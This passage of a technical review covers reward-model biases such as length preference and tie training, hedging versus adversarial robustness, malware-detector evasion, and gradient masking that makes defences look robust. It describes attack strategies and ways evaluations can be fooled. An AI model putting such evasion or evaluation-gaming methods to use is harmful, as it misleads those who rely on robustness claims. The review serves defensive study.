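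Their experiment is better evidence that a bias against wordy answers exists than that this explanation of it is correct. It compared finished reward models that differed in more than their training data, and did not test one model before and after the data were selected. The bias also depends on the task. Fein and colleagues describe the Skywork model from the penalty experiment as overcorrected, yet on RewardBench2, a broader set of prompts, its scores still rose with length (rank correlation 0.267). A developer who added a length penalty to improve the model's scoring of general requests could worsen its bias against wordy maths answers.

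### Tie training

Tie training, a method from 2026, reduces reliance on spurious cues without requiring the developer to name them. The developer collects pairs of answers that are about equally good and adds them to the ordinary preference data. They label each answer in a pair as better half the time, either by choosing at random or by including the pair twice with opposite labels.

If m is the difference between the scores that a model gives the two answers, the loss on a pair in both orders is

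loss = −ln σ(m) − ln σ(−m)

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The loss is lowest, at 1.39, when m is zero, and rises to 2.25 when m is 2. Because the answers are equally good, any difference in score must come from spurious cues, and training reduces it. A fixed length penalty can overshoot, but this loss stops pushing once the two scores are equal.

The developers of tie training proved that ordinary preference training leaves some weight on spurious cues, even with unlimited data, when a model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Adding ties reduces the weight on cues that differ within the tied pairs. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as lobby size and street number were spurious, but they matched the right choice almost perfectly in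 training.

| Training data | Correlations unchanged | Spurious correlations removed | Spurious correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differed little in spurious cues | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differed strongly in spurious cues | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so extra data alone cannot explain the larger gain on reversed correlations. But the task was artificial, the model was small, and the results include accuracy but no measure of confidence. The reversed test also applied the same change to every example and did not search for the most misleading hotel description.

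Tied pairs must also vary enough to separate the cues. Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to length and confidence, and in every tied pair the longer answer is less confident by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so the scores are equal and the loss does not reduce either weight. Pairs that differ only in length, or only in confidence, would get unequal scores, which the loss would penalize. The people or models that identify ties can also introduce bias. If they tend to mistake length for quality, they will rate a padded answer above an equally good short one and leave that pair out of the ties.

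## What hedging protects, in the output and across cues

The hedging argument relies on both a fall in confidence and claim 5, that hedging resists attack. Whether claim 5 holds depends on the kind of hedging. Lower confidence in the output can make a wrong answer less harmful, but it doesn't make it harder for an attacker to cause one. Drawing on several cues can, depending on what the attacker can change.

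### Lower confidence with the same answers

Temperature scaling hedges only in the output. With two classes, it divides the log-odds z(x) of an input x by the temperature T. At T = 2, log-odds of 4 become 2, and confidence falls from 98.2% to 88.1%, but the answer stays the same.

An ideal attack finds a misclassified input within the attacker's limits whenever one exists. Because the model misclassifies exactly the same inputs at every temperature, the ideal attack succeeds in the same cases and robust accuracy stays the same. (Real attacks are not ideal, and extreme confidence can mislead some of them, so a temperature change can appear to affect robustness.)

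Some penalties have the same effect as raising the temperature. If a penalty halves both weights in the two-cue logistic model, every log-odds value halves too, as it would at T = 2. The penalised model is less confident, but the same changes to the input still flip its prediction.

### How far an attacker must move an input

A short derivation shows what does determine how easily an attacker can flip an answer. Call the size of the log-odds, |z(x)|, the margin. Let L be the model's sensitivity, the most that the log-odds can change for each unit of change in the input:

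|z(x + δ) − z(x)| ≤ L × ‖δ‖

To flip the answer, the attacker has to bring the log-odds from z(x) to zero or past it, a change of at least |z(x)|. The right-hand side must therefore be at least that large, which gives

‖δ‖ ≥ |z(x)| / L

The smallest change that could flip the answer is the margin divided by the sensitivity. A temperature of T divides both by T, so the ratio stays the same.

In a linear model the bound is exact, because the attacker can move the input in the most sensitive direction. If L is 2, an input with 99% confidence has log-odds of 4.60 and needs a change of 2.30 to flip the answer, while one with 80% confidence has log-odds of 1.39 and needs a change of 0.69. Within one linear model, the least confident answers are therefore the easiest to flip. The relation is looser in a neural network because sensitivity varies across inputs. A confident answer can be close to the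 boundary if the log-odds change steeply around that input.

We learn much less about which of two different models is easier to fool by comparing their confidence. Suppose one model has log-odds of 4 and a sensitivity of 4, and another has log-odds of 2 and a sensitivity of 1. The second is less confident (88% against 98%), but an attacker has to change its input by 2 instead of 1 to flip its prediction. If the second model's sensitivity were also 4, a change of 0.5 would be enough, making it easier to fool than the first.

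The same uncertainty applies to the corrected classifiers whose confidence fell. DBR masks influential words and penalises the resulting changes in the output, so it may lower sensitivity as well as the margin. Its published confidence curves can't show which of the two fell more.

### When lower confidence limits the damage

Hedging in the output can still help people who use the probabilities. When they stake money or effort according to a model's confidence, log loss is a reasonable measure of the harm. Suppose a model is always equally confident in its answers, which are right unless an attacker flips them.

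| Confidence | Log loss when right | Log loss when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |

If the attacker flips a share f of the answers, the less confident model has the lower average loss when

0.22 × (1 − f) + 1.61 × f < 0.01 × (1 − f) + 4.61 × f

This holds once f is above about 6.6%. Below that, the cost of hedging on untouched inputs outweighs the savings on flipped ones.

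The best constant confidence for a given f is 1 − f, so 80% is ideal if the attacker flips one answer in five. This kind of hedging amounts to calibrating the model on the attacked inputs, and it requires the developer to guess how often attacks will succeed. Guessing too high or too low can increase the loss. If nobody attacks, the 80% model's loss is 0.21 higher per input than the 99% model's. If every attack succeeds, its loss is 1.61 per input, more than twice the 0.69 for a model that always answers 50%.

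None of this matters to a system that simply acts on the likelier answer, but it may matter to one that can abstain. Suppose a system declines to answer when its confidence is below 90%, or log-odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to get through has to push the log-odds down to −2.20, while one who only wants to disrupt the system just has to push them below 2.20. The table lists the required changes in log-odds at T = 1.

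| Log-odds at T = 1 | Temperature | Clean confidence | Change that forces a refusal | Change that gets a wrong answer through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 98.2% | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | none needed | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 99.8% | 3.8 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 95.3% | 1.6 | 10.4 |

At the higher temperature, an attacker must change the first input by 8.4 instead of 6.2 to get a wrong answer through, but the system now declines to answer even when the input is unaltered. The system still answers the second input at T = 2, but an attacker can force a refusal with less than half the change.

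The developer could accept and refuse exactly the same inputs by keeping T = 1 and raising the threshold to 98.8%. Setting T = 2 halves the log-odds, which takes the square root of the odds. An answer therefore passes the 90% threshold (odds of 9 to 1) only if its original odds were at least 81 to 1, or about 98.8%.

Abstention would work better if the model's confidence fell on attacked inputs and stayed high on clean ones. Temperature scaling can't produce this pattern with two classes, because it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. The shallow RBF network from 2014 came closer, as it was far less confident in its mistakes under attack than in its predictions on clean digits.

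### Spreading weight across cues

Suppose four cues each take the value +1 or −1, and one linear model has weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has weights (4, 0, 0, 0). If all four cues are +1, both models give the answer +1 log-odds of 4, which is 98.2% confidence.

An attacker now flips the first cue to −1. The even model's log-odds fall to 2, so it still gives the same answer, with 88% confidence. The concentrated model's log-odds fall to −4, so it gives the wrong answer with 98.2% confidence. The attacker would have to flip three cues to make the even model answer −1, because flipping two would produce a tie. The split model in the earlier duplicate-cue example had the same advantage.

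If cues can take values in between, the even model's advantage depends on the attacker's limit. There are three common ways to measure the size of a change:

- If the limit is on the total change across all cues, the attacker spends it on the cue with the largest weight. The sensitivity L is therefore the largest weight.
- If the limit is on Euclidean distance, the best attack changes each cue in proportion to its weight, and L is the square root of the sum of squared weights.
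- If every cue may change by up to the same small amount, the attacker changes all of them, and L is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Dividing the log-odds of 4 by these sensitivities gives the distance to the boundary.

| What the attacker's limit measures | Distance with even weights | Distance with one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Total change across cues | 4 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 1 |
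| Largest change to any cue | 1 | 1 |

With d cues instead of four, the even model's distances are d, √d and 1. Spreading weight therefore gives the most protection against someone who can make a large change to a few cues, like the person who puts a cow beside a sedan. In this example, it gives no protection against someone who can change every cue slightly.

It can even make that second kind of attack easier. Suppose one strong cue equals the label, and 100 weak cues each equal a tenth of the label. A model that gives every cue a weight of 1 scores 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 on a +1 example. An attacker who lowers every cue by 0.2 lowers the score by 101 × 0.2 = 20.2, which flips the answer. The weak cues added 10 to the score, but the attack removed 20 through them. A model that uses only the strong cue still scores 0.8 after the same attack.

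A model can hedge across cues without losing accuracy. Suppose each of the four original cues matches the label 73.1% of the time, independently given the label. Each cue then has log-odds of 1, so the correct weights are (1, 1, 1, 1). A model with these weights is calibrated and, with ties broken at random, is right 82% of the time. A model that puts a weight of 4 on the first cue and ignores the others is 98.2% confident but right only 73% of the time. It is also easier to fool by flipping a cue.

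A correction can also increase hedging in the output while reducing hedging across cues. Removing cue a from the independent-cue model lowered average confidence but let an attacker who controls only b change every answer. The hedging argument depends on a corrected model having both kinds of hedging, and this model gained only lower confidence.

### Training against missing features

Researchers studied the risk of relying too much on one feature well before the recent work on shortcuts. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers to withstand the loss of features, such as words that spammers stop using or camera pixels that fail. They compared their method with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

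Their method, FDROP, imagines an opponent who may set up to K features of each training example to zero. With a label y of +1 or −1, feature j contributes y × wⱼ × xⱼ to the score for the correct answer. The opponent does the most damage by deleting the K largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, the loss on one example is

loss = max(0, 1 − y × w·x + s)

The classifier has to score well even after losing the features that help it most. In the four-cue example with K = 1, the even model would still score 3, while the concentrated model would score 0. Globerson and Roweis point out that an ordinary penalty on the weights also spreads them out, but without accounting for which lost features would do the most damage in a particular task.

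Their first test used artificial data with 20 features, one of which influenced the label much more than any other. As they deleted that feature from more test examples, the SVM's error rate rose while FDROP's stayed roughly constant.

They then trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, using 50 examples of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in the test images. FDROP's error rate rose less than the SVM's. On a public set of 4,601 emails, FDROP was better at detecting spam even before the researchers deleted any words, perhaps because the SVM had overfitted to only 50 training emails. On a second set, from one researcher's own mailbox, FDROP was better with up to 20 of the 185 words deleted. With more words deleted, both classifiers did no better than always choosing the more common class.

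These results show that relying on more features can protect a model when some are lost, but they are weaker evidence that it protects against an attacker. In the digit tests, the researchers deleted pixels at random instead of choosing the most damaging ones. They also chose K using separate examples with the same number of deletions as the test, and a developer facing a real attacker would not know that number.

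### Even weights in malware detection

Demontis, Melis and colleagues ran a much closer test of the hedging argument in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). They studied Drebin, a system that detects malicious Android apps. Drebin records which of many text strings an app contains, such as a permission it requests, a system function it calls or a web address. A linear SVM then adds up the weights of the strings that are present and classifies the app as malware if the total is high. The researchers kept the 10,000 most informative strings.

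An attacker wants to make malware pass as harmless by changing as few strings as possible. If the attacker changes K strings, the average fall in the score per change is at most the average of the K largest weights, and so at most the largest weight. This follows from the limit on total change in the table above, since each string can change only from 0 to 1 or back. Demontis and colleagues therefore limited the size of each weight during training and called the result Sec-SVM.

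They also tested an intermediate method, which trains 50 SVMs on random subsets of the apps and strings and averages their weights. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged one and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. An attacker would need to change at least two strings to lower the ordinary SVM's score by 5 points, and at least ten to lower Sec-SVM's score by the same amount.

Smaller weights may also reduce the margin, so they don't prove on their own that a detector is harder to evade. The researchers simulated an attacker who knew every weight and changed the most influential strings first. The attacker could add any string but remove only those in the app's code, since removing a requested permission would break the app. Because the detector is linear, changing any other set of the same number of strings couldn't lower its score further, so gradient masking can't explain the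 results.

The researchers set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless apps. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two strings. Sec-SVM's rate did not fall to 60% until the attacker had changed fifteen. (Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen is 7.5 times two.)

Attacks on the ordinary SVM mostly added strings that the detector associated with harmless apps, such as a permission to use stored credentials, while attacks on Sec-SVM mostly removed strings common in malware. Demontis and colleagues consider removal harder in practice because a mistake can stop the app from working. The count of changed strings may therefore understate how much effort Sec-SVM adds for the attacker.

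Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM, so it fits the hedging argument's description of a less accurate model that is harder to fool. But the averaged detector had the highest detection rate without an attack, above 96%, and its weights were also more even than the ordinary SVM's, so spreading the weights did not require giving up accuracy. The robustness came from hedging across cues, and the study did not measure confidence in the output.

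Enough changes to the malware will defeat any such detector. A separate attack modified malware to resemble typical harmless apps. After many changes, the strings recorded for the malware and the harmless apps were nearly the same, and no choice of weights could separate the two.

Demontis and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Xu and colleagues that links each penalty to a kind of attack. A penalty on the largest weight defends against attackers who change a few features a lot, while the ordinary L2 penalty defends against those who change many features slightly, within a limit on Euclidean distance. Spreading weight evenly is therefore not a general defence, as the example with 100 weak cues also shows.

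### Many features that carry the same cue

The malware detector took individual strings as input, but a neural network builds its own internal features, and many of these can depend on the same cue. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 5. In training, the 1s usually had a red background and the 5s a green one, though a small range of colours appeared with both. The digit's shape always indicated the correct digit.

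The network's last layer used 32 features. Addepalli and colleagues counted a feature as representing colour or shape if its correlation with that property was above 0.9. By this measure, 26 features represented colour and 4 represented shape. The network was right on 99.9% of images like those in the training set, but on only 59.1% when the background colour was random.

They explain this with a simple linear model. Two cues, x₁ and x₂, are equally informative about the label, and the classifier chooses the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares) that keep every training example a fixed margin from the boundary. If each cue appears once, both get a weight of 1. If x₁ appears d times, every feature gets a weight of 2/(d + 1), and the total weights become

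weight on x₁ = 2d / (d + 1), weight on x₂ = 2 / (d + 1)

With five copies, the total weight is 1.67 on x₁ and 0.33 on x₂. All six features have equal weights, but changing the background colour changes every colour feature at once, so the classifier hedges less than the equal weights suggest. On an input where both cues equal 1, the score is 2 with or without the copies. An attacker who can alter only x₁ has to lower it by 2 to bring the score to 0 if there are no copies, but by only 1.2 if there are five. Weights therefore need to be even across the things an attacker can change separately, which may be far fewer than the network's features.

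Addepalli and colleagues propose a remedy called the feature reconstruction regulariser. It retrains the last layer so that a second, simple model can reconstruct all the internal features from the network's output. An output that depends almost entirely on colour would contain too little information about shape to allow this reconstruction. They prove that, in the linear model, the regulariser gives the copied cue the same total weight as the single one.

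In the digit network, retraining the last layer this way raised accuracy on randomly coloured images from 59.1% to 64.9%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 99.9% to 99.6%. The output's correlation with the colour features fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and its correlation with the shape features rose from 0.61 to 0.65, so colour still had the greater influence.

A second experiment paired each handwritten digit with a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each digit always went with the same class of photograph, so either image was enough to identify the label. To measure how well the network could use the photograph alone, the researchers replaced the digit's internal features with their average.

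| Training | Accuracy with both cues | Accuracy with the photograph only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| Last layer retrained with the regulariser | 99.9% | 59.1% |
| Rest of the network then retrained as well | 99.8% | 68.1% |

The standard network's internal features contained more information about the photographs than its output used. When the researchers kept those features and trained a new last layer on pairs with shuffled digits, the network reached 65.1% on the photographs. Here, too, the network became less dependent on one cue without losing ordinary accuracy. But replacing a cue with its average is a milder test than an attack, which would replace the digit with a misleading one.

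The regulariser can also fail if it applies to the whole network from the start. Many copies of a single cue are easy to reconstruct from the output, so the network may stop learning complex features. Addepalli and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer first, then keep it fixed while they train the rest.

### Equal accuracy on clean images, unequal accuracy under attack

The displacement argument's claim 3, that a corrected model is easier to attack, also depends on which cue the model uses. Two classifiers that each rely on a single cue can be equally accurate on clean images but perform very differently under attack. Netrapalli's lecture slides, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, compare a model trained on images where colour perfectly predicted the label with one trained on images where shape did. The attack searched for the small change to each image that increased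 the loss most.

| Cue the model uses | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99% | 53% |
| Shape | 99% | 85% |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would see no difference between these models. A correction that shifted a model's reliance from shape to colour could make this attack much easier, and the opposite shift could make it harder, even if accuracy and confidence stayed the same.

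The comparison is informal. The slides give the size of the change as 0.1 without explaining how it was measured, and they don't report the models' confidence or how much the results vary between training runs. The ranking also depends on what the attacker can change. An attacker who could redraw the digit would fool the shape model but not the colour model.

A related experiment by Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues (2022), in *DAFT*, helps to explain why colour was fragile. They trained a network to distinguish tops from shoes in small clothing images. The backgrounds ranged from red to green, with tops on the redder half and shoes on the greener half. A small change can move a colour near the middle from one half to the other. For example, a background with red at 140 and green at 115, on a scale of 0 to 255, belongs with the tops. Lowering red by 25 and raising green by 25, about a tenth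 of the scale, moves it to the shoes. The outline of a shoe is still recognisable after a change of that size.

When Nasery and colleagues attacked the images, the changes were mainly to colour. They measured the average change in each internal feature relative to its original value, and the largest was 11 for colour features and 0.4 for shape features. These ratios may exaggerate the difference, because even a small change to a feature that starts near zero is large in relative terms. But they are consistent with the network being far more sensitive to the attack through colour than through shape.

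Nasery and colleagues then kept the network's internal features and retrained only the last layer on attacked images, to reduce its reliance on features that the attack could easily change. Accuracy rose from 60% to 64% on images with random colours and fell from 99.9% to 99.5% on images like the training set. The small gain with random colours shows that moving weight from a fragile cue to a sturdier one can also help when the fragile cue merely becomes uninformative. Neither test used attacked images, so the results don't show how much harder the retrained network was to attack.

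## Badly scaled confidence that only looks like robustness

Changing a model's temperature doesn't change which inputs it gets wrong, but it can hide those errors from an attack that uses the model's probabilities to find them. A model can therefore look more robust than it is, whether it hedges in its output probabilities or has become overconfident.

### How an attack loses its signal

An attacker rarely knows in advance which small change will flip an answer. Most attacks test which changes lower the probability of the correct answer and then pursue the most promising ones. On images, they usually follow the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. In a two-class model, let z be the log-odds of the correct answer, T the temperature, and p = σ(z / T) the model's probability for that answer. The gradient of the log loss is then

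gradient of loss = −(1 / T) × (1 − p) × gradient of z

The gradient of z gives the attacker the direction of the decision boundary, and temperature affects only the factors 1 / T and 1 − p that multiply it. Suppose z is 4. At T = 1, 1 − p is 0.018. At T = 0.01, it is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, far below 10⁻⁴⁵, which is roughly the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store. The computer rounds the gradient to zero, so the attack cannot start. A high temperature also weakens the gradient, but only in proportion to 1 / T, so underconfidence has to be far more extreme to have a similar effect.

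Words can't change by small amounts, so many attacks on text remove or replace one word at a time and record how far the probability of the correct answer falls. In this invented example, the second word matters much more than the first. The last three columns give that probability as a 32-bit number.

| Input | Log-odds | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 6 | 99.8% | 100% | 50% |
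| Without the first word | 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 50% |
| Without the second word | 2 | 88.1% | 100% | 50% |

At T = 1, the attacker can tell that the second word is the better target. At the other two temperatures, all three probabilities round to the same number, so the attacker has to guess.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to fail in this way is defensive distillation, proposed by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. The developer then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and deploys it at a temperature of 1.

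Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped a second kind of attack.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed why the original attack failed. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits (raw scores) by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. On handwritten digits, the average size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. The deployed network skips the division, so it is almost completely certain of every answer, and its gradients vanish.

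Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before calculating the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack. The attack then made the distilled network give the wrong answer they had chosen for 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels, although they caution that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

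Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks, each of which succeeded on every image tested. Distillation may still have had a small real effect. When the attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong answer, the average Euclidean change it needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small colour photographs. The paper also left unexplained why a simple one-step attack kept failing even after the logits were divided by the temperature. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a modified version.

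### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Distillation made networks overconfident at deployment, but other defences lowered confidence. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 100% with a lower one, such as 90%. With two classes and a 90% target, the loss is lowest at log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20, and rises if the model becomes more confident. Logit squeezing adds a penalty on large logits. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) proposed the two methods as ways to imitate the effect of adversarial training on a network's logits using little compute.

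Both methods reduce the margin, so they raise the minimum change an attacker needs only if they reduce the sensitivity by a larger factor.

A related method, logit pairing, trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) paired each image with an attacked version of itself and reported that accuracy on ImageNet under a standard gradient attack rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes later work that got around the defence by running the same kind of attack for more steps.

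*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined logit squeezing and a version of logit pairing that uses only clean images. Both distorted the loss so that gradient attacks had trouble finding errors, "without providing actual robustness". Attacks found the errors when they started from many random points and tried many settings. The paper did not test label smoothing. Its results also show that recalibration is limited, because dividing the logits by a constant can correct their scale but can't smooth a bumpy loss surface.

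### Gradient masking in other defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness in defences that had little to do with confidence. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed they withstood attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

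Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can mask gradients, and an answer to each:

- If the network includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- If the defence makes random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
- If a long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables.

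The two defences that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, with different limits on how much the attack could change the input.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of gradient masking. The signs are that a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without access to the gradient beats one that has it, random guessing finds errors that a gradient attack misses, an attack fails even when it can change the input without limit, and loosening the limit on changes does not make an attack more successful. They warn that these signs may not cover every case. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound.

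### Text classifiers made over- and underconfident on purpose

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of miscalibration. The researchers fine-tuned three language models, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, to classify tweets, news articles and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with each review labelled positive or negative. After training, they changed only the temperature to make some models extremely confident and others extremely unconfident. They then ran four standard attacks that replace words or alter their spelling.

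Raina and colleagues also studied models that had become overconfident by accident. A published adversarial training method, DDi-AT, produced models with an average confidence of 99.97%. They traced this to a step that rescales every training update to the same length. Adding that step to ordinary training also raised average confidence, from 97.1% to 99.96%.

They fitted a new temperature on clean validation examples to remove the effect of the confidence scale. They attacked a copy of the model with this temperature, then gave the resulting texts to the original model. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on film reviews under three of the attacks, before and after recalibration.

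| Model | Average confidence | Textfooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% → 17.8% | 20.4% → 20.5% | 20.1% → 20.1% |
| Underconfident | 50.0% | 21.0% → 17.8% | 25.2% → 20.9% | 32.2% → 22.0% |
| Overconfident | 99.98% | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% |

Overconfidence made the model look about three times as robust under these attacks, but recalibration removed nearly all of the gain. Under the fourth attack, BAE, accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%, and recalibration reversed that gain too.

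Raina and colleagues also compared how the attacks ranked words in the ordinary and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for Textfooler. In a two-class task, a ranking based only on how far each word lowered the probability would be the same in both models if the arithmetic were exact, so rounding probably explains much of the disagreement.

Underconfidence had a smaller effect on film reviews but a large one on news articles, where the underconfident model's accuracy under Textfooler was 59.2%, compared with 31.6% for the ordinary model. The two models give the same answer to every text, so the gain in robustness cannot be real. A developer who tested a hedging model only with standard attacks could easily mistake such a gain for evidence that hedging works.

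Recalibrating the underconfident model was also harder. Fitting the temperature on clean examples failed, leaving the model's average confidence at 50%. The figures in the table come from a second method, which searched for the temperature at which an attack on validation texts did the most damage. An evaluator should therefore check that recalibration has changed the model's confidence.

Reusing attacks from another model was a weaker test. DDi-AT had 52.5% accuracy on Textfooler texts that had fooled the ordinary model, but 18.4% when the researchers attacked a recalibrated copy of DDi-AT itself. At least one gain was real, however. When DDi-AT was trained with seven steps per attack instead of three, its accuracy under PWWS after recalibration was 31.2%, compared with 20.5% for the ordinary model.

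### A real but smaller gain from training temperature

Training at a higher temperature can improve robustness, because it affects what the model learns. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on the film reviews at a temperature of 200, with the same rescaling of updates as before, and tested it at a temperature of 1.

| Attack | Trained at T = 1, recalibrated | Trained at T = 200, not recalibrated | Trained at T = 200, recalibrated |
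|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
| Textfooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% |

For the last three attacks, between a fifth and a third of the apparent gain remained. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

Raina and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attack has to change them more. But this helps only if the model's sensitivity doesn't grow by the same factor. Part of the gain survives, which suggests that training changed more than the scale, though they leave the explanation to future work.

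The benefit also varied between tasks. On the full set of news articles, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under the Textfooler attack from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only 10,000 training articles, the same temperature raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. The experiments covered classifiers, not language models that generate answers.

Even where the gain was real, it is weak evidence for hedging in the output. The model was overconfident at its deployed temperature of 1, and its advantage remained after recalibration removed most of that difference.

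### Recalibration and adaptive attacks in recent evaluations

A hedging model's robustness should count as evidence only if it survives both recalibration and adaptive attacks. Recalibration tests whether the scale of the probabilities was hiding errors, while adaptive attacks test for other obstacles to attack, such as random changes or a bumpy loss surface.

The same rule applies to the displacement argument. If a correction makes a model overconfident, standard attacks may find fewer errors even if the model has become easier to fool. Comparing corrected and uncorrected models without recalibrating them can therefore hide the harm that the argument predicts.

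Only some evaluations from 2025 and 2026 follow the rule. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained image networks at temperatures up to 100 and attacked them at a temperature of 1, as in the original tests of defensive distillation. They argue that this setting leaves the attack's gradients intact, but distilled networks' gradients vanished in the same setting. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 raised accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 0% to 94.3%, close to the clean accuracy of 95.1%. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy rose only from 19.2% to 37.3%. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 37.3%, and without recalibration the results do not show how much of the gain from 19.2% is real.

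By contrast, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) investigated the problem before drawing conclusions about robustness. It tested networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Some were so confident that their probabilities rounded to exactly 1. For one network, the attack's gradient was zero at the first step on all 1,000 ordinary bubble images tested. The researchers traced the zero gradients to rounding and used a modified version of the DLR loss, which divides one difference between logits by another so the logits' common scale cancels.

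*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports a similar check on its own defence, which resisted standard gradient attacks but had near-zero accuracy under an attack with the DLR loss. Adding a penalty on the logits greatly improved its accuracy under that attack. But given the history of logit squeezing, success against one more gradient attack is limited evidence of robustness.

Other papers test for gradient masking without recalibrating. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced one defence's gradient with random noise and found the attack worked about as well, which suggests the real gradient had been of little use. *DRIFT* (2025) compared its defence's gradients with measured changes in the loss and found close agreement. This makes missing or incorrect gradients unlikely, but an attack that follows accurate gradients can still get stuck in a local optimum if the loss surface is bumpy.

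*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) deliberately hides the signal. It multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number at each query, to mislead attackers who can see only the model's probabilities. This may slow such an attacker down, but it doesn't change the model's answer to any input. With three or more classes, an attacker who receives all the probabilities could also cancel the random number by taking differences between their logarithms and dividing one difference by another.

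## Bayesian uncertainty under attack

Temperature scaling changes a model's confidence on attacked and unaltered inputs alike, so it doesn't help a system decide which answers to withhold. Many researchers have hoped that Bayesian neural networks would instead become less confident mainly on attacked inputs.

An ordinary neural network has one setting of its weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over many settings, called the posterior, which favours settings that fit the training data. It makes a prediction by averaging over them:

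probability of label y at input x = average over weights w of p(y | x, w)

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a deep network, so developers draw a sample of networks, often 50 or 100, and average their outputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the true posterior if it runs long enough, but is practical only for networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights. Approximations that need less computation include dropout, which switches off random units at each prediction, and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

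### Noise and lack of knowledge

A prediction of 50% can mean that the outcome is random, like a coin toss, or that the model has not learned enough to tell. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. A Bayesian network can separate them using entropy, which for two classes is 0 bits when a prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is 50%:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each network's prediction + disagreement between networks

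The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much we would learn about which weights are right from seeing the true label.

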